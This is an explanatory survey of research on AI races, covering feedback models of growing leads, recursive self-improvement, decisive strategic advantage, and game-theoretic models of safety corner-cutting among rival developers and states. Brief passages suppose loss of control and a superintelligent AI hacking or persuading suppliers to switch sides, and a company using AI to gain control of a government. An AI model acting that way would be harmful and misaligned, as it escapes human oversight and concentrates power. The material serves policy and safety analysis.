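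A developer can profit from a model without selling access to it. CNAS lists internal use as one of four markets for AI companies, and gives the example of a company using AI to target its advertisements better. A developer can also use an unreleased model in its own research, including work on the next model. CNAS warns that governments would struggle to manage the risks of internal use, because companies can keep so much of it hidden.

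## When would a lead in AI grow instead of shrinking?

A developer that uses its best model to build the next one could get further ahead with each generation. Its rivals will still copy its products and hire its staff, so its lead grows only if its models add to the lead faster than copying and hiring reduce it. Sytsma modelled this mathematically for RAND's report on decisive economic advantage. The model covers two countries or blocs of countries, but similar feedback could operate between companies.

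### Two blocs and four gaps

In Sytsma's model, both blocs have AGI that can replace a human worker in any job. One bloc is ahead, and its lead consists of up to four gaps.

| Gap | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: how good each bloc's AI is | Learning from the AI already in use | Diffusion to the follower |
| Deployment: how much work AI does | Better AI, which is worth using for more tasks | Imitation, a shortage of new uses, too little hardware |
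| Hardware: chips, data centres and power | The leader's higher income, which pays for more | Building by the follower |
| Other capital: ordinary machines and buildings | The leader's higher productivity, which attracts investment | Wear and tear |

The leader's extra income comes from its advantages in technology, deployment and other capital. If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, the income gap fully reflects the gaps in technology and deployment. If it responds slowly, about 70% of those gaps shows up in income at first, and the rest follows as capital builds up.

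Sytsma gives the leader a head start of between three months and two years and then lets it fade. After that, the lead lasts only if the gaps sustain each other. Since the gaps are ratios, it is easiest to count them in doublings. A technology gap of one means that the leader's AI is twice as productive as the follower's, and a gap of two means that it is four times as productive. Call the technology gap T and the deployment gap D. If hardware is plentiful, two equations decide what happens:

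- yearly change in T = (b × D) − (p × T)
- yearly change in D = (r × T) − (q × D)

Here b is how much use improves AI, for instance because its mistakes provide data for the next version, and r is how much improving AI increases its use. The decay rates p and q are how fast each gap would close if nothing sustained it. The lead grows if b × r is greater than p × q.

In an illustrative case that Sytsma calls a "scaling wall", b is 0.05, r is 0.1 and both decay rates are 0.25. The lead shrinks because b × r (0.005) is smaller than p × q (0.0625). A technology gap of one doubling can sustain a deployment gap of 0.1 ÷ 0.25, or 0.4 doublings, the size at which the yearly gain from better technology equals the yearly loss. That deployment gap can in turn sustain a technology gap of only 0.4 × 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 0.08 doublings, which is 8% of the original gap.

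In the "development flywheel" case, b and r are both 0.9 and the decay rates are both 0.2, so the product of b and r (0.81) is much larger than the product of the decay rates (0.04). One doubling of technology can sustain 4.5 doublings of deployment, which could sustain about 20 doublings of technology. The lead grows even though AI does no AI research and the technology gap on its own would close by about a fifth every year. Sytsma chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured b or r for AGI.

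A flywheel like this would soon run short of chips and electricity. The leader learns from AI only by running it on hardware, so learning would then depend on the hardware gap. The lead keeps growing only if the leader's extra income buys hardware, and that hardware produces learning, faster than diffusion closes the technology gap and the follower's own building closes the hardware gap. In the flywheel case the lead still grows, but the gap, counted in doublings, now takes about four and a half years to double instead of one. This case also assumes that the leader is willing to spend roughly 10% of its GDP on AI hardware each year, which Sytsma compares to wartime mobilisation.

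In another illustrative case, the "stable gap", scarce hardware keeps the lead from growing. Here b × r is 0.08 and p × q is 0.0225, so the lead would grow if hardware were plentiful, but the leader turns too little of its income into hardware.

The technology equation changes if AI does the research that improves AI. A better model then helps its owner find the next improvement sooner, and this effect may outweigh diffusion, so the technology gap grows by itself. Sytsma treats this case as an intelligence explosion. The value of p becomes negative in the equations, and the lead then grows for any values of the other terms within the ranges Sytsma considers.

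### What the simulations assume

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, 20% to 24% of them converged, and in another 39% to 62% the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. If two blocs started level, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to get that far ahead. In the remaining runs, the gap widened so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

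Extending the head start from three months to two years made a hundredfold gap more common but had almost no effect on how many runs converged. In this model, the feedback determines whether a lead grows, and the head start affects how large that lead becomes within 20 years.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma reports in the accompanying post that the median time to reach that gap was about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one.

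These shares depend on the range Sytsma assumed for the technology term, so they are not probabilities. Each run drew the term at random from between −0.30, where the technology gap closes quickly, and 0.5, where it strongly reinforces itself, with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so technology was self-reinforcing by assumption in about 2,500 runs. Of those, 1,942 (78%) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. If Sytsma had assumed that diffusion always outweighs self-reinforcement in technology, about one run in twenty would have ended in a hundredfold gap, instead of about half.

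The upper limit of 0.5 depends on several guesses. Sytsma starts with an estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, and assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast. He then assumes that half of the progress counts towards the quality of AI in general, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives diffusion. The two sides of this debate disagree about how much survives. If a tenth did, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.2.

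The follower in the model also never tries harder as it falls behind. Sytsma acknowledges that if it did, some of the gaps that widen without limit would instead be finite, though very large. He presents the simulations as a study of how the feedback behaves, not as a forecast.

He also tested whether a follower could still rescue itself after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. In the more effective of two strategies, "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's AI research and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware.

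| Hundredfold gap avoided by year 20 | Weak denial | Medium denial | Strong denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an intelligence explosion | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Runs without one | 30% | 68% | 93% |

Acting earlier helped. During an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked in about a quarter of cases if the follower began while the gap was still small. But the poor results in the first row depend heavily on the assumption that denial policies have small effects. Medium denial lowers the technology term by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06. If the term is 0.25, the middle of the self-reinforcing range, strong denial reduces it to 0.19 and the lead keeps compounding. A policy that interrupted the leader's research altogether might do much better, but Sytsma did not test one. The second row is based on only about 80 runs.

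### Does AI already speed up its own improvement?

The simulation results therefore depend mostly on whether having better AI speeds up a developer's progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers hired nobody and bought no more computers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that a 1% increase in the efficiency of a developer's methods lets the developer add improvements more than 1% faster.

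The same threshold determines whether research alone widens a lead. Suppose developers A and B have equal staff and computers and learn nothing from each other, but A's methods are twice as efficient. To stay twice as efficient, A has to add improvements at twice B's rate. Its lead grows if its better AI lets it add them 2.3 times as fast as B, but shrinks if it can add them only 1.7 times as fast.

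A developer could fall short of this threshold even after automating all its research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that this may not happen if good ideas get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research.

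Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, they roughly estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Developers' reports of how much AI helps their engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, a 9% gain per point makes research about 2.4 times as productive, while a 15% gain makes it about 4 times as productive. The frontier has recently taken about nine months to gain ten points.

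Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was rising, so the latest figure may well be higher. But engineers' reports may exaggerate the gain. AI may also speed up coding much more than it speeds up model improvement, just as it raised code changes on GitHub much more than releases.

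The threshold is uncertain too, partly because it depends on how much progress past research has produced. Estimates of how fast AI methods become more efficient range from threefold to tenfold a year, or from 1.6 to 3.3 doublings. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much they spend on research staff and on computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the computing power that automated researchers themselves use.

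Computing power for experiments is one likely bottleneck. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. If testing an idea takes thousands of chips for a week, a developer with a million AI researchers may just end up with more untested ideas. Researchers have tried to measure how far extra labour can make up for fewer experiments, but the results are unclear.

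AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose the programs that run a model's calculations waste half of the chips' capacity. AI could find a way to use it all, but that would double the speed once, with no further gain possible. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts" in AI progress, some of which may die out. A spurt might still matter if the leader could use it to buy up chips or take rivals' customers before it ended.

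AI could become much better at improving AI programs without becoming much better at work that customers pay for. A developer in this position might have a growing technical lead but little extra income. Sytsma's model leaves out this possibility, because any improvement in technology in the model raises the productivity of the whole economy.

Financial feedback is easier to observe. A better model brings in revenue, which buys chips and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening at AI companies, though they expect it to work more slowly than feedback through research. The two effects add up, so together they could make progress self-sustaining even if neither would be enough alone.

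### Who gets the benefit of faster research

Faster research helps the leader pull away only if its rivals do not speed up as well. Many people expected that, if AI progress were gradual, trade, theft and coalitions of weaker rivals would prevent anyone from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disagreed. ("Soft takeoff" here means something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.)

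He argued from military history that, since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years had probably been enough for one side to dominate the other. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and four months should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, and he thought an AI project had a reasonable chance of keeping one for a few years.

Kokotajlo later decided that this last step was badly flawed, and explained why in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 useful ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival acquires 10 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If the rival's progress then becomes ten times faster, it can acquire those 30 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader now needs 300 ideas that its rival lacks.

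Whether the leader can get so far ahead in ideas depends on where its ideas come from. If it makes nearly all its discoveries itself and keeps them secret, its private stock of ideas grows as its research speeds up, and a three-year lead stays three years long. But if 90% of the discoveries it uses are public, they help its rivals just as much, and its lead in time shrinks quickly. Similarly, a six-month lead is supposed to become worth ten years of progress when research runs twenty times faster, but it will stay six months long only if the leader makes most of that progress itself.

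Kokotajlo still thought a gradual transition could produce a decisive advantage if it was uneven enough. He guessed that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be enough, though he gave no calculation. He also reported that Paul Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company that might gain control of the US government by using its AI to lobby and campaign, not one that went to war with the United States.

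AI developers currently seem closer to the case in which ideas are shared, because they learn a lot from each other's papers and former employees. Automated research could change this, since AI systems, unlike human researchers, don't leave to work for competitors. Kokotajlo argued in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that once AI does the work, hardly any humans will know the important secrets, so rivals will have nobody to recruit as a spy.

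Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay under discussion, agreed that spying would become harder. But he suspected that rivals learn more from products and announcements than from spies, and a developer that wants revenue will keep selling products. He also doubted that copying would stay slow while invention sped up, since rivals could use AI to copy. He and Kokotajlo found that they had been picturing different situations. Kokotajlo imagined rivals going months or years without comparable AI, whereas Davidson imagined rivals that had somewhat worse AI or could buy access to the leader's.

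### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025), applies similar reasoning to whole economies. Economic growth has recently been roughly exponential, so if two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would do more work and produce more output, so that larger economies might grow faster. (Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.)

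Suppose country A's economy is twice the size of country B's, and each country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy. At the start, A grows by 10% a year and B by 5%. After five years, A has doubled and B has grown by a third, so A is three times the size of B. After nine years, A is eleven times the size of B. A year later, the formula would make A's economy infinite, so something has to slow growth before then.

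Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away like this. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if everyone else traded freely, the other 75% would behave like a single larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, and Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would take the American share to about 70%.

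No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by Taiwan's TSMC. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country with 60% of world output would still have 60% of the smaller total, so it could go on to outgrow the others. But countries would lose equal shares of their output only by chance. A country that had AI but no chip factories might lose a much larger share than its suppliers.

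Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If American AI companies competed for business, they would sell their services to German manufacturers, for example, and German workers would use American AI to build better robots, which would then make more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales, and China might supply the customers instead.

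Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is a group of American allies that excludes authoritarian countries, as they have begun to do with AI chips. Such a group might hesitate, because if 51 equal partners out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could forbid a breakaway.

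Davidson considers it less likely that a company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled once a year, which was his estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would have about $1.7 trillion. He later thought faster doubling more plausible, because the company's AI might have improved greatly by the time the company started building, but he still thought it probably wouldn't outgrow the world.

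### How suppliers and rival states could respond

A leader's suppliers can refuse to cooperate. Davidson expects that a company with the best AI would find it much quicker to work with ASML than to replace it. If a rival is six months behind, ASML can demand a large share of the profits or wait and deal with the rival. Kokotajlo answers that a superintelligent AI could buy the company, hack it or persuade its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubts that hacking would work, since companies like ASML already keep important information on offline machines and in employees' heads. But ASML's bargaining power depends on having another customer to wait for, and Davidson concedes that a leader able to stop anyone else from building comparable AI for years would have a massive advantage.

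Other states could also use force. Kokotajlo thinks that even a small nation with a long enough head start in an intelligence explosion could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict blockade. States that expected to fall permanently behind would have a strong reason to attack or blockade it.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised the problem of nuclear weapons in an exchange with Davidson. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. By this comparison, even the hundredfold gap in Sytsma's simulations might not let a leader dictate to a nuclear-armed follower. Sytsma's model covers only income, not military power or alliances.

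Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. He replied that a country so far ahead economically would also be far ahead in technology, and might eventually be able to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before it could use them. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani told Luisa Rodriguez that this would be a huge gamble. Even if AI made a first strike 95% effective, an opponent with 1,000 warheads would have 50 left. The attacker would need to be almost certain of success, but could never rehearse the strike against the real target. They think a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons might be the most plausible method, but a country could not test that in advance either.

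## Why would rivals who expect a decisive prize take less care?

Rivals who expect a decisive prize must choose how careful to be before anyone knows whether a lead in AI can bring one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of that choice. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and researchers who model AI races still build on it.

### A race between two teams

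In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.

A winner with safety level s succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins and succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. So e measures how much better it is to win than to come second, either because the prize is large or because the teams hate each other.

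Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can win only by going just below s − Δ. It has two options:

- Accept defeat, which is worth s × (1 − e), because the leader's AI is safe with probability s.
- Undercut the leader, which is worth about s − Δ, because the follower then wins with a riskier AI.

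Undercutting is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), or equivalently if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore has to choose a safety level of Δ/e or less to stay in front. It has no reason to go lower, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the follower could beat a leader that chose complete safety by dropping its own safety to just under 0.8. Winning this way would be worth about 0.8 to the follower, compared with 0.5 if it accepted defeat. The leader would then cut its own precautions slightly to get back in front, the follower would cut again, and so on. The leader is secure only when its safety level falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, because the follower then expects 0.2 whether it undercuts or accepts defeat.

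The leader wins, as it would have in a careful race, but now with a 60% chance of disaster. Both teams are worse off than they would be with complete safety on both sides. The leader now expects 0.4 instead of 1, and the follower expects 0.2 instead of 0.5.

If the lead is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and still win, so there is no risk of disaster. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The pressure to cut corners therefore grows with the size of the prize and shrinks with the size of the lead. By this reasoning, the danger is greatest when rivals are nearly level and expect the winner to take everything. The leading AI developers are only weeks or months apart, so they are in this situation if they expect a decisive prize.

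### What teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that don't know who is ahead. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. If µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the chance of disaster is lower in every version of the model. If µ is close to 0, the teams take no precautions.

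Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Not knowing who is ahead encourages care, because a team that cuts its precautions may spoil a win it would have had anyway. If two teams are equally careful, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, which we can value at 1. If one team cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises by about five percentage points, a gain of about 0.05. But the cut also adds a 10% risk of disaster to the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.05. The gain only just equals the loss, so both teams stay safe. With five teams, each starts with only a 20% chance of winning, so the loss from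 the same cut falls to 0.02 and the team gains overall by making it.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak. A disaster is then likely only if the winner is weak, which means that all the teams are weak. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge of capabilities, but public knowledge is not always more dangerous than private knowledge. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both know everything. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when capability is private and skill matters a lot. At the same enmity but a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster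 from 3% to about 1.3%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores and can see roughly how they compare, although unreleased models hide part of the gap.

In the model, the teams choose only once, they all feel the same enmity, and only the winner's precautions matter. The model also has two simplifications that have caused more argument, which are that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy and that no team can decide to stop.

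### When each side thinks it is safer

A developer may also race because it fears a disaster. If it thinks its rival is careless, it may see getting there first as a safety measure. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan calculates how much this motive adds to the incentive to go first.

Tan starts with two sides that are equally safe. Let V be the value of a safe AI to the side that deploys it first, I the cost of deploying it, D the harm a catastrophe would do to each side, and π the probability that the AI is safe. The side that comes second gets none of the prize.

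- Going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- Coming second is worth −(1 − π)D.

The expected harm from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares them. The advantage of going first is πV − I.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 200 and π is 0.6. Going first is then worth 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, and coming second is worth −80. A side in this position deploys its AI even though it expects a loss, because coming second would be worse. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". If the harm D were 2,000, both outcomes would be far worse, but going first would still be better by 50.

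If a side believes its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the advantage of going first becomes:

π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If a side thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, a harm of 200 gives a premium of 200 × 0.1, or 20, and the advantage of going first rises from 50 to 70. If the harm is 2,000, the premium is 200. The expected harm no longer cancels out, so greater harm gives a frightened developer more reason to hurry. Tan concludes that even a serious accident might speed up the race by making each side more afraid of what the other would build.

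Both sides can hold this belief, though at most one can be right. Tan names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as leaders who have justified building advanced AI in this way. Their statements are weak evidence of their motives, because a company racing for profit would have good reason to say the same thing.

The belief may still be correct. If one developer really is safer and its rival is about to deploy, going first reduces the danger. But the developer has to stay safer while it hurries. If rushing lowers its chance of building a safe AI from 60% to 50%, it has lost the safety advantage that justified going first.

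### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who think an AI race is unavoidable describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues along these lines that an arms control treaty for superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up.

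The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risks. If the benefit of being first is greater than the perceived cost of accelerating, both countries tend to accelerate. If the cost is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. In this model, repeated choices and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes worsen the outcome, but adding existential risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

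The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, uses a simpler model to show where the change happens. In the model, if neither side builds superintelligence, neither gains or loses. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains as much as the other loses. If the builder loses control, both sides suffer the same catastrophe. If both build it, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first AI matters.

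Suppose winning is worth 10 to side A, losing is worth −10 and a catastrophe is worth −90. A's expected results are then:

| | 5% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only B builds | −14 | −26 |

When the risk is 5%, A and B each do better by building, regardless of what the other does. They end up with −4.5 each, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is 20%, each does better by building if the other builds, and by holding back if the other holds back. This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. It can end with both building or both holding back, and both would prefer the second.

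The change comes when the risk of catastrophe equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm of a catastrophe. Here that is 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10%. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the figure is 1%. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote that mutual restraint could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". In this model, that would be true only if the harm of a catastrophe were no greater than the value of winning.

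These results differ from Tan's because the essay compares a different pair of choices. Tan assumes that if one side doesn't deploy its AI, the other will, so he compares the last two rows of the table, where the expected harm from a catastrophe is the same and cancels out. The essay compares the first two rows, where a side that holds back can prevent the catastrophe altogether. Both calculations are correct, and which one applies depends on whether a side believes its rival would hold back too.

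### How much trust holding back requires

Even if the race is a trust dilemma, the two sides may not trust each other enough to hold back. In the example with a 20% risk, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is more than about 44%. If the risk is 11%, just above the point where the race becomes a trust dilemma, A has to be about 90% sure that B will hold back.

According to the essay, the point where the game changes does not depend on how bad it is to lose. This is true in the model, but how much A must trust B before holding back does depend on it. If losing to B were worth −50 instead of −10, then at a 20% risk A should hold back only if it thought B was less than about 29% likely to build. Aschenbrenner's fear of falling permanently behind can therefore keep a race going even if both sides would prefer to stop.

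Cooperation is also harder when each side believes its own AI is safer. Suppose each side puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% from its own AI and 20% from its rival's. Each then does better by building, whether or not the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet each believes that if both build, the chance of a catastrophe is 12.5%. If both sides' AIs were equally risky, that chance would be high enough to create a trust dilemma instead.

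### Reasons to hold back

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is self-defeating. They address people who want the United States to race because they believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that other states know this.

Katzke and Futerman reply that if the prize is decisive, losing states would have reason to attack. They see three ways to avoid a serious risk of war, none of them promising. The other states might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be nobody to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, but a project that large would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be close and would leave little time for safety.

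They add that an AI able to defeat the armies of great powers would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. AI would probably have to improve very suddenly to give one country such an advantage, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country, so a race to protect democracy from a Chinese superintelligence might end democracy in the United States.

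Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, but with those numbers each side would do better by holding back whatever the other did, and there would be no dilemma.)

A government might race even if it feared for human survival. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. If it regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than extinction, building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20% chance. But if an agreement lowered the chance of China building one to 5%, waiting would become the safer choice.

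The argument is persuasive to anyone who accepts its premises. It is less persuasive to people who expect AI to bring a large but gradual advantage, because a rival would have less reason to start a war and researchers would have more time to keep AI under control. Katzke and Futerman also leave open how likely a loss of control is, and a government that thinks the chance is tiny might still prefer to race.

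### Would a larger lead make both sides careful?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend the model from Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice* by letting a catastrophe be worse than any defeat. Two states choose whether to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause until they can build superintelligence safely. One state still wins the prize after a pause. The main variable is C, the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The earlier model in effect sets C to 0.

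Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. Both states may race, both may pause, or each may be willing to pause only if the other does. In the fourth, which they call "subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races.

Suppose the winner takes everything, neither state is ahead, and the better-prepared state is fairly sure to win. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other does, and above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, a joint pause becomes possible once C reaches about 0.8.

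A larger lead has mixed effects. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. If C is 2.5, the leader pauses, because it will probably win anyway and wants to avoid a catastrophe. But the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12% to about 38% by racing while the leader pauses, so it races. It will pause only if C is above about 3.6, compared with 1.6 if the states were level.

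In the two-team race with known capabilities, a follower that was far behind gained nothing by being reckless, because the team with the higher score always won. If luck also affects the result, such a follower may take more risks because it has little chance otherwise. A large lead therefore allows the leader to be careful, but it may not reduce the follower's risk-taking.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more harmful, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence includes expert warnings, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the creation of government AI safety institutes. Most of this dates from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has since promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. The earlier evidence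 may therefore not reflect what the American government now believes.

### The beliefs that decide the matter

People who disagree about which game describes the race often disagree about how good it would be to win. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that a leader might want to win as much as they fear doom, if winning meant shaping the whole future or personally escaping old age. If a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, holding back makes sense only if the risk exceeds 50%. The commenter also thought losing might be less terrible than people assume, because most of the loser's values would survive if the winner shared many of them. Each side would then need less trust in the other.

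It also matters whether the loser's AI can cause a catastrophe. Most of these models assume that it can't, because the first superintelligence would prevent or defeat any later one. Suppose instead that each side's AI carries an independent 20% risk of catastrophe. If both build, the chance of a catastrophe is 36%, because there is a 64% chance that both AIs are safe. With the values in the table, A would do better to hold back even if B raced, because it would expect −32.4 if it also built and −26 if it left B to build alone.

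Finally, the answer depends on whether the rival is racing. Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not yet doing so. If they are right, and the risk of catastrophe is high enough to make this a trust dilemma, an American government that races out of fear would give up its best outcome, in which neither side races. It might also convince China that it has to race.

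## How do the number of rivals and what they know of each other change the risk?

Several AI companies are close to the frontier, they watch each other's releases, and they can change pace at any time. A game between two players who each choose once leaves out these features. Three economic models from 2026 include some of them. In two of the models, more competitors make the race more dangerous. The third has only two firms and shows when they would slow down voluntarily.

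### More firms, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build AGI first. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm's progress to AGI. The first firm to build AGI gets a large prize, and a catastrophe caused by any firm harms them all.

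If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it comes. To see why this can happen, suppose an industry has 100 people working on speed and 100 on safety, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the people working on speed. With two equal firms, one that moves a fifth of its safety staff to speed raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, a relative gain of 9%. With ten equal firms, the same proportional cut in safety raises a firm's chance from 10% to almost 12%, a relative gain of 18%. The smaller firm gains proportionally more because its move adds fewer people to the industry's total working on speed, so its share of that total rises more.

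When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $150 billion, and is otherwise worth $100 billion to the winner. Building it then has an expected value of −$25 billion, so a firm without rivals would not build it. But with five equal firms, each expects to lose $65 billion if it stays in the race and $75 billion if it quits, because the other four may still cause the catastrophe. In an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

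Quitting could still make sense if it made the race much safer. In this example, one firm quitting would have to lower the chance of catastrophe from 50% to below about 43%. The two players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* face the same problem.

Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that binds everyone would reduce the pressure to neglect safety, so a company can want the rule even if it is unwilling to slow down alone.

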